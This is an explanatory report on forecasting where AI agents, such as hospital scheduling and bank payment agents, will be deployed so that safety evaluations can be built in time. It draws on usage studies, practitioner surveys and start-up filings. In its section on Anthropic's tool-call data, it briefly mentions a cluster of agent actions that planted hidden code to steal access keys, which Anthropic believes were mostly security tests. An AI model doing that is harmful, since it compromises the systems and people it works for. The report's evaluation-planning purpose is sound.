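# Forecasting where AI agents will be deployed in order to prioritize safety evaluations

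## What is being forecast, and why does it matter for safety evaluations?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or moving money. A safety evaluation is a repeatable test of whether an AI system behaves safely. Some evaluations are domain-specific, meaning that researchers build them around the tasks, tools and harms of one field, such as hospital scheduling or bank payments. These take months to build, and researchers can't build them for every field at once, so they have to choose which fields to cover. To have a test ready when agents reach a field, they have to choose that field in advance. Forecasting deployment means looking for evidence of where agents will be used next, so that researchers can choose with less guesswork.

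In October 2025 UnityAI, a start-up in Nashville, launched a platform of AI agents for outpatient scheduling, according to DHInsights' *UnityAI launches agentic AI platform to tackle outpatient scheduling and no-shows* (2025). One of the agents connects directly to the medical records system and reschedules cancelled and missed appointments, according to the company's description in the trade publication HIT Consultant. If a hospital planning to use such an agent that year had looked for a public test of whether it rebooked patients safely, it would very likely have found none. Nine months after the launch, Hasan, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare*, still knew of no earlier work that tested scheduling agents for correctness, safety and cost together. In the same month, Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026) of Amazon's health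 AI group, in *PatientAgentBench*, found no existing benchmark for agents that both talk with patients and act for them. Each team supplied its own test, so the gap is now narrower.

Those tests show roughly what the hospital lacked. Hasan and colleagues wrote 680 synthetic scenarios, 130 of them about changing or cancelling appointments, to test their scheduling agent, CareConnect. Each scenario specifies the preceding conversation, the tool calls the agent should make and the things it must not do. CareConnect completed 91.8% of the tasks and responded correctly in 96.0% of the safety-critical cases, such as patients reporting chest pain. The scores are weak evidence about any hospital's agent because Hasan and colleagues tested their own system on invented patients, but the same test design would work for a hospital's agent.

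Vatanparvar and colleagues studied a subtler failure. In their example, two agents receive the same request and both book an appointment correctly. One never asks how ill the patient is, while the other asks, notices a dangerous drug interaction and moves the patient to an urgent remote consultation. A test that checked only the calendar would score them equally. When the team tested ten models on 1,200 scenarios, the pass rate for triage (judging how urgently someone needs care) ranged from 32% for the weakest models to 88% for the strongest.

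### Settings, arrivals and autonomy

A setting is a specific task in a specific kind of organisation, such as rebooking outpatients at a hospital or approving refunds at a bank. A whole sector, such as healthcare, is much too broad to write test scenarios for. A setting is high-stakes when one wrong action there can seriously harm people, finances or essential services. Rebooking is high-stakes because, although a routine eye test can usually wait an extra week, delaying a cancer follow-up by three months can seriously harm the patient.

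Arrival is the date when agents enter routine use in a setting, as opposed to a pilot or an announcement. This date can be hard to determine. Kayser (2026), in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*, reported that Amazon's phone agents for hospitals can now manage routine calls on their own, including calls to schedule a visit. The product had launched earlier in the year with appointment management in preview, a stage before general release. Temple Health in Philadelphia went live with it in June. Temple's manager described using it for patient verification, on thousands of calls a week, and looked forward to adding prescriptions, portal passwords and general information. Booking was not among these current or planned uses, so the June launch does not establish when scheduling agents arrived there.

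Autonomy is how far an agent acts without a person directing or approving each step. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) points out that autonomy depends on how someone configures the system, not on which tools it has. The same rebooking agent, with the same calendar access, can suggest a slot for a clerk to confirm or make the change itself and text the patient.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with scoring, and it usually measures ability rather than safety. *HealthAdminBench* (2026) tested whether agents can operate healthcare administration software and found that the best agents were still far from reliable on complete tasks. An agent could do well on such a benchmark and still put an urgent patient into a routine appointment slot. Some benchmarks, such as PatientAgentBench, score clinical safety as well as ability.

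### The chain from signal to avoided harm

A deployment forecast helps an evaluation builder only if five conditions hold in turn, any of which can fail: a signal appears, agents then arrive in the setting, the organisations running them give them autonomy, errors there cause harm, and an evaluation would have reduced that harm.

Some agent deployments produce no public signal. Advocate Health and ECU Health, two American health systems, have begun deploying agents for administrative tasks with a no-code platform from the records company Epic, according to HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026). A hospital that builds its agent this way doesn't need a start-up and may not publish any software, so anyone counting new companies or public tools could miss it. Counts can also be too high, because a funding round, a press release and ten news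 articles may all reflect one event.

A real signal may still not be followed by deployment. In October 2026 the appointment-booking company Zocdoc opened its service to outside agents that book on a patient's behalf. *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive called this a "contrarian move", because much of the industry remains wary of agents. Zocdoc is only one company, and medical practices may or may not want agents to book with them.

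A deployed agent's autonomy can vary within a single phone call. Kayser reports that Amazon's agents handle routine requests alone but pass a caller to staff when the matter is urgent or when the patient is frustrated or asks for a person. In this setting, whether the agent recognises the calls it should hand over matters more than the number of approvals. Testing this is different from testing booking accuracy, and a forecast of only "autonomous scheduling" would not have shown the need for this test.

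Harm may also come from users giving up, rather than from an agent taking a wrong action. *NHS AI Receptionist Can't Understand Yorkshire Accents* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that an AI receptionist called EMMA has struggled with Yorkshire accents, and that the patients' group Healthwatch Rotherham reported frustration and worries about exclusion. Some patients said they skipped the doctor as a result, according to *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor* (Landymore, 2026). These are complaints, without a count of missed diagnoses, but they suggest how a small error turns into a health problem when the patient gives up. An operator who counts completed bookings would miss these patients.

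Reports of success have the same blind spot. Clay Bavor, co-founder of the agent company Sierra, said that one of its agents had doubled mammogram scheduling in an outreach effort. *Sierra says an AI agent doubled mammogram bookings* (Health Data Management, 2026) points out that Bavor did not name the provider or say how many women were then screened. The article suggests following the original list of eligible patients through to completed exams. An evaluation builder would need roughly the same data to know whether bookings by agents help or harm.

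Evaluation builders are most likely to take the last link for granted. An evaluation reduces harm if it covers the failure that occurs, is ready in time, and leads someone to change a decision. Recordings of local callers could have caught EMMA's trouble with accents, which typed scenarios would have missed. The triage scores from Vatanparvar and colleagues are more promising for changing decisions, because a hospital that sees scores ranging from 32% to 88% can choose a different model.

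Each step depends on the ones before it, so the chances multiply. If each of the four steps after the signal has an illustrative 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the full chain holds about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). Even if a builder's predictor of arrival is excellent, the chain still fails in a setting where clerks will go on approving every change, or where no hospital would act on the test.

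### Which sector, which setting, which agents act alone

Discussions of AI adoption often merge three questions: which sectors adopt AI, which settings get agents, and which agents act without approval. A hospital can adopt AI widely without using an agent to manage appointments. Amazon's hospital product, for instance, also includes software that drafts notes from consultations and helps with medical coding. A hospital that bought it for those functions would count as an AI user in a survey, but its answer would be no evidence about whether agents rebook appointments.

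The data often cannot separate the questions either. Stein notes that user surveys often fail to distinguish agents from language models in general, which include ordinary chatbots. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024), an earlier proposal, did separate the questions. It suggested that governments request figures from AI companies including usage by industry code, the intended use of a request (such as screening CVs or therapy) and the degree to which an application uses tools. These correspond fairly well to sector, setting and autonomy.

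The fit is worst for autonomy. Tool use shows what an agent could do alone, but what it does alone depends on how its owner configures it, as Stein's later definition implies. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes a more direct method: inspecting the code that runs an agent and scoring it for impact and oversight, without running the agent. This avoids the cost and danger of a live trial. However, an outsider will rarely have the code for a hospital's agent, and the hospital can change its approval rules a week after the inspection. Evidence is therefore plentiful on sectors, patchy on settings, and scarce on the agents that evaluation builders worry about most, those that act without anyone's approval.

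### How to judge a leading indicator

A leading indicator is a measurement that tends to change before the event of interest. Dai and colleagues (2026) found one in posts on a ChatGPT forum, where talk of emotional dependence on the chatbot rose sharply nearly six months before journalists first reported the problem. This is encouraging, but it concerns chatbots rather than agents, and a single case doesn't show how often forum talk surges and nothing follows.

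Judging an indicator requires counting its failures as well as its successes. A hit is a flagged setting where agents are later deployed, a false alarm is a flagged setting where they are not, and a miss is a setting where agents are deployed without a flag. Suppose an indicator flags 20 settings, and within a year agents are deployed in eight of them and in four that it did not flag. It has eight hits, 12 false alarms and four misses, so 40% of its flags were correct and it flagged two-thirds of the settings where agents were deployed.

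The value of that result depends on how well a simpler method would have done. The natural comparison is to assume that present trends continue and name the 20 settings where agent use is already growing fastest. If this method would have caught seven of the 12 arrivals, the indicator caught one more. The indicator could still be worth having if its warnings came earlier.

Evaluation builders need months of warning, because a correct forecast is useless to them if it comes too late. According to Health Data Management, Bavor said that the insurer Cigna went from a first conversation with Sierra to live use in 56 days. This is a vendor's figure for one customer, but it suggests that a signal that appears only when buyer and seller start talking could give builders less than two months. Earlier signals, such as the founding of a company, give more time but probably more false alarms, since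 many young companies fail or change their product. A false alarm wastes months of a builder's work, but missing a deployment can leave patients with an untested agent.

The scoring rules also have to be set before the results are known. They must list the settings, define what counts as arrival, and say how long to wait for an indicator's predictions to come true, because almost any flagged setting will count as a hit if given a decade. Even then, a forecast can count as a false alarm because of the evaluation it prompted. If the evaluation exposes a serious fault and hospitals hold off buying, the agents never arrive.

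### From monitoring to forecasting

The idea grew out of proposals to monitor AI after its release. In October 2024, Stein and colleagues argued that governments relied too heavily on tests made before deployment. They reasoned that such tests cannot fully predict what a system will do in the world, because risk depends on how people use it and because connecting a model to new tools can extend its abilities unpredictably. They drew partly on the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which monitors drugs after they go on sale and can add a warning or withdraw the product. They wanted governments to collect data on where companies build AI into their products, how people use those products and what goes wrong. Linking the three would let governments compare a cluster of incidents with the amount of use behind it.

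This plan was mostly for seeing where AI was already being used. A few of the suggested uses were about the future, such as measuring the growth of applications to decide where research should go. By 2026 the emphasis had shifted to spotting new uses and risks earlier. Stein, by then at the UK AI Security Institute, treated newly published agent tools as early indicators of wider use. Other safety researchers were calling for fast, broad screening for unknown risks before release, and for forecasts that draw on usage data.

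The most direct evidence for such forecasts is a record of how much each industry uses a model and for what, which is held by the companies that host and sell the models. Stein and colleagues expected commercial sensitivity to be one of the main obstacles to sharing this data, since competitors could use it to find gaps in the market. Outside forecasters therefore rely on public evidence: new companies, government purchasing, business surveys and published agent tools.

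## Where do AI agents work now?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published part of its usage data in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Its researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls made through the public API, the interface that thousands of customers use to build Claude into their own software. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as opening a file, retrieving a patient's record or sending a message.

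Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the calls, so they had Claude read each one with the instructions and conversation around it, assign it to a field of work, and score it from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant a mistake would have no consequences, and a 10 meant the action could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, and a high score meant it seemed to be operating independently. The researchers then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores in each. They use the scores to compare actions and put little weight on any single number.

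Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the calls, far more than any other field. Cosmic, a software vendor that wrote up the study's chart, lists back-office automation at 9.1%, marketing at 4.4%, sales at 4.3%, and finance and accounting at 4.0%. Across all fields, 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

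The 73% figure probably overstates how often a person was involved. When the researchers checked Claude's judgments, it was nearly always right that nobody was involved, but it sometimes found a person where there was none. Probably more than a quarter of calls, then, had nobody involved. And 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 calls. The separate percentages don't show how many of those went ahead without anyone's approval, which is what an evaluation builder would most like to know.

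The study plotted risk against autonomy, and only a few clusters scored high on both. The riskiest example, planting hidden code to steal access keys, averaged 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, but Anthropic believes that many such clusters are security tests. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and only 3.2 for autonomy. Trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7 for autonomy and just 2.2 for risk, which seems low for an agent that trades by itself. The researchers could not tell whether any of the trades went through, so the score doesn't reliably show how much money was involved. A cluster's average can also be low even if a few of its calls are dangerous.

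The sample dates from late 2025 and early 2026. The closest later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions with one product, the coding agent Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. Unlike the February snapshot, it shows how use changed over time. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software (deploying it, configuring it and monitoring live systems) rose from 14% to 21%. This matters for high-stakes settings because a mistake in a live system can affect users immediately. In a typical session, people still made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. However, the study excluded sessions that ran without a person at the keyboard. Anthropic says these are a substantial share of activity,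 and they probably include many of the least supervised agents.

### Counting deployments instead of actions

A survey of people who build agents found a very different mix of fields from the one in Anthropic's tool calls. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) collected responses from 306 practitioners between July and October 2025. They described 86 systems that were in production or in a pilot, and the team could classify 69 of these by field. Of those 69, 48% were in technology, 44% in finance and banking, and 42% in corporate services. Finance's share is about 11 times its share of Anthropic's tool calls.

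Much of this gap probably comes from what each team counted. A coding agent edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error and edits the file again, so it can make hundreds of calls in an afternoon, while an agent that checks a loan application might make five. Anthropic lists this among its study's limitations, and its *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) describes the same effect in Claude Code, which splits coding work into many smaller calls. Pan and colleagues counted each system once, however busy it was. The February data therefore don't fully support The Decoder's headline, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, because a field can have many agents that make few calls.

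Another part of the gap comes from overlapping categories. A system could belong to several fields, which is why the top three shares add up to 134%. Respondents described their field in their own words, and three annotators sorted the answers, sometimes disagreeing about whether a system belonged under corporate services or under finance and banking. An agent that processes invoices for a manufacturer might well have counted as finance.

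The sample may also have favoured finance. Pan and colleagues recruited mainly through events and an online course at the University of California, Berkeley, a practitioners' meetup and professional networks, and they expect respondents to skew towards their own contacts. Several co-authors work at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, which also helped fund the research. It is unclear how much this affected the result, if at all. The sample is also small, and the 44% in finance represents only about 30 of 69 systems. Even a random sample of 69 would have a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points either way, so the order of the top three fields could easily be different. Because the team counted pilots as deployed, some of the finance agents may not have reached routine use.

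An invented example shows how far the choice of measure can change the ranking. Suppose ten companies use agents. Three are software firms with one coding agent each. Five are retailers, each with one agent that tracks orders and another that issues refunds. Two are banks, each with one agent that releases payments between businesses.

| Companies | Tool calls per day | Agents deployed | Money the agents can move per day |
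|---|---|---|---|
| Three software firms | 90,000 | 3 | $0 |
| Five retailers | 5,000 | 10 | $50,000 |
| Two banks | 1,000 | 2 | $10 million |

The software firms make 94% of the calls, the retailers run two-thirds of the agents, and the banks' agents control more than 99% of the money. If annotators filed the five refund agents under finance as well as retail, finance's share of deployments would rise from 13% to 47% without any new deployments. Money is also an incomplete measure, since a coding agent that cannot move money could still break the software that a bank uses for payments.

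The choice of measure affects any forecast that extrapolates present trends. Someone who extrapolates from tool calls will tell evaluation builders to work on coding, and someone who extrapolates from deployments will probably add finance. Counting businesses, as the US Census Bureau does in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, or counting published agent tools would produce different rankings. Tool calls are a rough guide to how often an agent could make a mistake, and deployments to how many organisations could use a test, but neither indicates how bad a mistake would be.

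### How organisations limit their agents

The studies agree more about how closely people supervise agents than about which fields use them. Pan and colleagues found that 68% of deployed agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. They also interviewed the developers of 20 systems. In 16 of these, the agent follows a sequence its developers set in advance. For example, an agent that helps clinicians get insurers to approve treatment always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. In another system, agents that investigate software faults write reports for engineers but cannot change the live system. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment with automatic checks on the results.

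These limits date from 2025. More recent interviews suggest that organisations have kept limits in place, even though models have improved a lot since then. *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026), an OECD working paper, describes conversations with practitioners in 25 organisations across 11 countries. The practitioners reported using agents in software development, cybersecurity, network capacity planning and public administration, among other areas. None of the organisations had given agents unrestricted autonomy. Many used checkpoints, where an agent works alone up to a set point and then waits for a person to review or approve the next step. The organisations mostly used agents for structured tasks where people could check the results and errors were limited or reversible.

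An agent's autonomy doesn't have to be limited much to count as restricted, though. A bank that lets an agent approve every refund under $500 can truthfully say that it restricts the agent's autonomy, yet the agent may still approve thousands of refunds a day that nobody reviews. A mistaken refund can be reversed, but only if someone notices it. Organisations that agree to discuss their governance with the OECD may also be more careful than most. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what kinds of limits organisations set than of how strict those limits are. They do give evaluation builders a specific behaviour to test, which is whether an agent stops at its checkpoint when a case is ambiguous.

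### The deployment overhang

In the February study, Anthropic argues that people give agents less autonomy than existing models could handle, a gap it calls the deployment overhang. If so, organisations limit agents only partly because the models cannot be trusted with more, and the pace of deployment depends on more than better models.

The evidence comes from Claude Code, where the researchers can follow a session from start to finish. They measured how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median stretch was about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth, whereas the researchers would expect a jump with each model release if better models were the only cause.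 They suggest that users were also learning to trust the agent and giving it harder tasks, while the product itself improved. The 99.9th percentile fell somewhat after mid-January, when the number of users was growing quickly.

Users' approval settings support the same conclusion. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without asking in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that many have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. However, people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, which weakens the comparison.

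Product design affects how autonomously an AI agent works, even when the model stays the same. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) rated autonomy on a five-point scale and found that conversations using Sonnet scored 0.26 points higher in Claude Code than in the company's chat and Cowork products. Across all models, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. These results fit the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy can be a deliberate design choice.

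The size of the overhang is unclear. Anthropic cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete software tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. That figure measures how long a person would need, not how long the agent runs, and it comes from tests in which mistakes had no real consequences. A 50% success rate would also be far too low for a bank to leave a payments agent unsupervised. The case for an overhang is fairly strong in coding but mostly untested in hospitals and banks.

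If the overhang exists there too, agents can arrive sooner without any new model. A hospital that has run a scheduling pilot for months may move it into routine use because staff have come to trust it. Autonomy can also rise after an agent has arrived. If clerks have approved an agent's rebookings for six months and corrected almost none of them, their manager could switch off the approvals in an afternoon. The hospital would not need a new supplier, contract or tool, so forecasters who watch only public evidence would probably miss the change. Forecasters who tie their dates to model releases would miss it too.

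Managers may have good reason to let agents act without approval, because people's attention is limited. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents in interactive use at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in the company's Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person. Anthropic builds the product and uses it far more heavily than most firms do, so a hospital may not face the same pressure for years. But any organisation whose agents spend most of their idle time waiting for approval could get more work out of them by requiring approval less often.

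The process is slower where agents' work is hard to check or companies have to reorganise to use them. Anthropic treats it as an open question whether other fields will follow software engineering, where people can run the code to see if it works. Checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance can take much more effort. Pan and colleagues give an example from insurance, where developers learned about their agent's mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals. Trust should build more slowly when feedback takes months. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. For evaluation builders, the overhang mostly widens the range of plausible arrival dates, especially on the early side.

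### What the evidence leaves out

None of these studies includes organisations that do not use agents. Finance's 44% is a share of the agents in the survey, not the share of banks that have one. To judge how far a setting is from widespread use, a forecaster needs to know how many hospitals or banks could have adopted an agent but haven't. The studies also don't record when agents arrived in particular settings, so forecasters can't use them to check whether a leading indicator gave early warning.

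Small deployments are especially hard to find. Anthropic drops any cluster that too few customers contribute to, to protect their privacy, so if two hospitals used agents to adjust drug orders, the published results would not show it. A new high-stakes use will usually start with a handful of organisations. Surveys have a similar problem, since a sample of 69 systems will probably miss a use that only a few organisations have tried.

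Evidence about autonomy is incomplete even for the agents that the studies covered. Anthropic sees the calls to its model but not the rest of the customer's system, where a person may review the result before anything happens. It also cannot reliably link a customer's separate API calls into one session, so an agent that takes 40 harmless steps towards a harmful result may look harmless throughout. Agents that run on other companies' models do not appear in its data. Pan and colleagues and the OECD interviewers relied on what practitioners told them, and a developer may not know how closely a customer's staff read what they approve. None of the studies tracked the effects of agents' actions on patients or account holders, so they cannot show which uses cause the most harm.

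Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which outside researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR studied Claude usage through a system designed to protect privacy. Anthropic believes these are the first public studies by outsiders of an AI company's own usage data. Each group chose its own research questions, so a future group could study which high-stakes settings are growing fastest, at least among Anthropic's customers.

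## Do new companies show where agents will be used next?

Founders have to commit to a use for agents before it is common. Someone who leaves a job to build scheduling agents for hospitals is betting that hospitals will buy them in a year or two, while an established supplier can wait to find out whether they do. In *Prompted to Start*, Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) apply this reasoning to generative AI. They expect its effects to appear in new companies before established ones, which usually adopt technology more slowly. They treat start-ups' choices as a leading indicator of wider economic effects.

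The records are also timely. Every American business with employees needs a tax number, and the U.S. Census Bureau publishes monthly counts of applications for one, by broad sector, going back to July 2004. The December 2025 figures came out on 14 January (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026). *Business Applications as a Leading Economic Indicator?* shows that growth in applications from likely employers tends to come before growth in total employment. Applications can therefore help predict the number of jobs in the whole economy, but evaluation builders need to predict something much narrower, such as whether banks will use agents to approve refunds.

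### Finding AI companies in tax filings

Applicants for a tax number give their business name, their trade name and their main line of business. Dinlersoz, Dogan and Zolas (2024), in *Starting Up AI*, searched these answers for AI-related terms in 60 million applications from 2004 to 2023. They removed false matches by checking the three answers against one another, and dropped cases such as investment vehicles. This left about 22,000 AI applications, fewer than one in 2,000.

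The search could not reliably separate businesses that planned to sell AI from those that planned to use it. A company building payment agents and a consultant who plans to write reports with a chatbot would each count once. According to a later Census Bureau chapter by Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses*, founders may also mention AI to sound sophisticated, or leave it out when it is a small part of the plan. The count covers all kinds of AI, and agents were probably a small part of that before 2023.

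The annual number of AI applications was stable from 2004 to 2011, began to rise in 2012, rose further from 2016 and jumped in 2023. In surveys, the share of businesses using AI then grew from about 3.5% in September 2023 to nearly 9.5% in May 2025, according to the same chapter. This is only weak evidence that applications are a leading indicator of use, because it consists of one jump followed by one rise, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 could have caused both.

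Professional, scientific and technical services, which includes consultancies and custom programming firms, supplied 56% of the AI applications. Finance and information (which includes software publishers) each supplied just under 10%. Surveys seem to show a different pattern. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 39.7% of businesses in information and 33.9% in finance and insurance used AI in early May 2026, compared with 19.8% nationally.

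Much of this mismatch arises because a sector with many new businesses will supply many AI applications even if few of its founders mention AI. In October 2022, professional services made up about 13% of applications of all kinds, finance about 4% and information about 2% (Gallacher 2026, *Firm Entry and AI Exposure*). Professional services and information therefore both appear roughly four and a half times as often among AI applications as among all applications, and finance about twice as often. This correction is rough because it compares a single month with a 20-year total, but it brings the filings much closer to the surveys.

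### From founders' plans to working companies

Many business applications never lead to a company with employees. *Expectations versus Reality in Business Formation* (2026) linked 17 million applications to their outcomes. On average, applicants overestimated how many people they would employ, mainly because many who expected to hire never did. Those who planned to hire and did so typically employed more people than they had forecast. Applicants with larger hiring plans were still more likely to hire and tended to employ more people, so a forecaster would do better to give their applications more weight than to count all applications equally.

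The comparison covers only staffing, so it doesn't test forecasts of deployment. The hiring forecast could be exactly right even if a founder planned to sell refund agents to banks and ended up selling them to clothing retailers.

Dinlersoz and colleagues found that applications to form AI businesses are more likely than others to lead to businesses with employees. They had led to about 1,300 by 2019. Dividing that number by the 22,000 applications would understate the success rate, because the 22,000 includes applications through 2023, when they jumped. These businesses had higher revenue and paid higher average wages than other new businesses, but were less likely to survive. A start-up that closes can still have correctly indicated where agents will be used. If one selling agents to hospitals fails because a rival sells better ones to the same hospitals, those hospitals will still use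 agents.

Counts of new employers appear much later than counts of applications. Gallacher notes that the Census Bureau had not yet published actual counts of new employers for applications made after 2022, so recent figures are projections. The bureau projected that applications made in December 2025 would lead to 30,438 new employers within a year. Gallacher's sector figures add up to about 478,000 applications for March 2026, so roughly 6% of a month's applications might lead to an employer within a year.

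Business applications may also surge only because starting a company has become cheaper. Between October 2022 and March 2026, total applications rose by about 14%, while applications from founders who planned to pay wages fell. Gallacher suggests that AI may be helping people start businesses alone. Bena and colleagues found that new start-ups in the industries most exposed to generative AI had about 25% fewer employees. If one person can now build and market a product that used to need a team, the number of companies selling scheduling agents could double without any more hospitals wanting one. The gap between applications and openings predates ChatGPT. Poleg calculates in *Business Applications Boomed. Actual Openings Didn't* that by 2023 applications were 95% above their 2015 level, while the rate at which new employers opened was only 6% higher.

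### Do founders follow customers or investors?

Bena and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, start-up formation rose 20% in industries highly exposed to generative AI, relative to less exposed ones. The difference was statistically significant from the first quarter of 2023 and grew over time. They measured exposure by how common the tasks people brought to Claude in December 2024 were in each industry, using Anthropic's data. Founders were therefore entering industries whose work people use AI for, which is encouraging. But the usage data come from two years after ChatGPT's release, when much of the new entry had already happened, so the study can't show that start-ups came first and use followed.

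Bena and colleagues distinguished AI-native start-ups, which sold products built on generative AI, from AI-enabled ones, which used it to run an otherwise ordinary business. A deployment forecast needs this distinction because the founding of an AI-enabled company, such as an online shop that answers customers with a chatbot, is little evidence of where anyone will deploy agents next. The study found that AI-native companies made up a growing share of the start-ups.

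Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, looked at which tasks start-ups' products might do. They took 844 tasks from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks. One example is analysing credit data to judge the risk of a loan, which is close to the level of detail an evaluation builder needs. They asked 1,500 workers how much they wanted AI to do their tasks, and 52 AI experts how far AI could already do them. The two ratings sorted the tasks into four zones:

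| | AI could do the task | AI could not yet do it |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers wanted it automated** | Green light | R&D opportunity |
| **Workers did not** | Red light | Low priority |

They then had a language model read descriptions of companies backed by Y Combinator, an accelerator that invests in very young start-ups, and match each company to one or more tasks.

The companies clustered by occupation, mostly around software development and business analysis, rather than in the green-light zone, where workers wanted agents and agents could do the work. The average number of companies per task did not differ significantly between zones, and 41.0% of the matches between companies and tasks fell in the two zones where workers did not want automation.

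This is a fair criticism of where investment goes, but it doesn't show that start-ups are bad predictors of deployment. Workers rarely decide what software their employer buys. Early use didn't follow their wishes either. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of use of Claude's chat service around the start of 2025. The experts were also judging the AI of early 2025, which was far weaker than today's, so a founder who chose a task they rated as infeasible may have started before AI could do it.

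The matches combine founders' judgment with investors' in a way that can't be separated, because Y Combinator chooses which companies to back. Shao and colleagues even use the companies as a stand-in for investment. Tax filings depend less on investors, since anyone can apply for a tax number. Bena and colleagues also found that new companies were spreading into regions with little venture capital, and that founders were describing themselves more by their technical skills and less by their ability to raise money. Investors' choices are still useful for forecasting, because funding may itself make deployment more likely. A funded company can probably afford the security reviews and months of negotiation involved in selling to a hospital.

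### Hits, misses and false alarms

The biggest obstacle to scoring this signal is that a start-up's sector code may describe its own business and not its customers'. UnityAI, the Nashville company whose agents rebook outpatients, could reasonably be coded as a software company, and a forecaster would then count it under information and not healthcare. Some of the 56% of AI business applications in professional services probably have the same problem. Counting all business applications in healthcare has the opposite problem. They rose 31.8% between October 2022 and March 2026, but they include clinics and home-care agencies that may never use an agent.

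The location of new companies can mislead in the same way. Drawing on older survey data, MIT Sloan quotes the researcher Kristina McElheran as saying that firms use AI in production in different places from where others invent and sell it.

According to the 2025 chapter, Census Bureau researchers and experts at Carnegie Mellon University explored the more direct approach of asking companies that produce AI about their business customers. The bureau judged this infeasible at the time, partly because confidential information was hard to protect. A list of customers by industry would have solved most of the problem with sector codes.

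Growth in applications to start businesses seems to have been a poor guide to agent use in finance. Finance has the highest AI exposure of the 19 sectors in Gallacher's data, its surveyed AI use is well above average, and it was one of the leading fields in Pan and colleagues' survey of deployed agents. But applications to start finance businesses rose only 6.7%, so a forecaster who ranked sectors by that growth would have put finance below education. Counting only AI applications might have worked better, and companies that sell to banks may again be coded under other sectors.

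Counting start-ups could miss uses that established suppliers such as Epic and Amazon introduce first, and better coding wouldn't fix this. If Epic adds a feature before any start-up offers it, the start-ups may never appear. The count still gives early warning when Epic copies a feature after ten start-ups have shown that hospitals want it.

How far in advance new companies would signal where agents will be used is also unknown. The Census Bureau measures the time between a business application and the company's first payroll, but not the time until a customer routinely uses the company's agent. Some start-ups also sell a product for years before adding an agent to it, so their founding dates are almost useless for predicting when the agent will be used.

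### A study that would settle it

No published study appears to have tested whether company formation predicts later agent use, by sector or by setting. Researchers could test this on past data, starting with AI-native companies founded in 2023 and 2024. They would match each company to its customers' tasks, much as Shao and colleagues did, but from archived descriptions written at the time. Companies rewrite their websites once they learn what sells, so current descriptions would make company formation look more predictive than it was.

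They would then flag the settings where these companies made up a fast-growing share of all new companies serving the same customers. Using the share corrects for growth in the number of new companies that happens because companies have become cheaper to start. For example, if 100 new companies sold to clinics in 2023, 10 of them offering scheduling agents, and 200 did in 2024, 20 of them offering scheduling agents, the number offering these agents doubled but their share stayed at 10%.

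Measuring the outcome would be harder. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) measured AI use by firm, business function and worker task, which is far more useful than a sector average. It found that workers can use AI when their firm hasn't adopted it, and firms can adopt AI that their workers don't use, so the proposed study would have to measure both. It would also need new questions on whether the system takes actions, whether that use is routine, and whether a person approves each step. Without the last question, a good score would show that start-ups predict where agents will be used, but not where the agents most in need of testing will be used.

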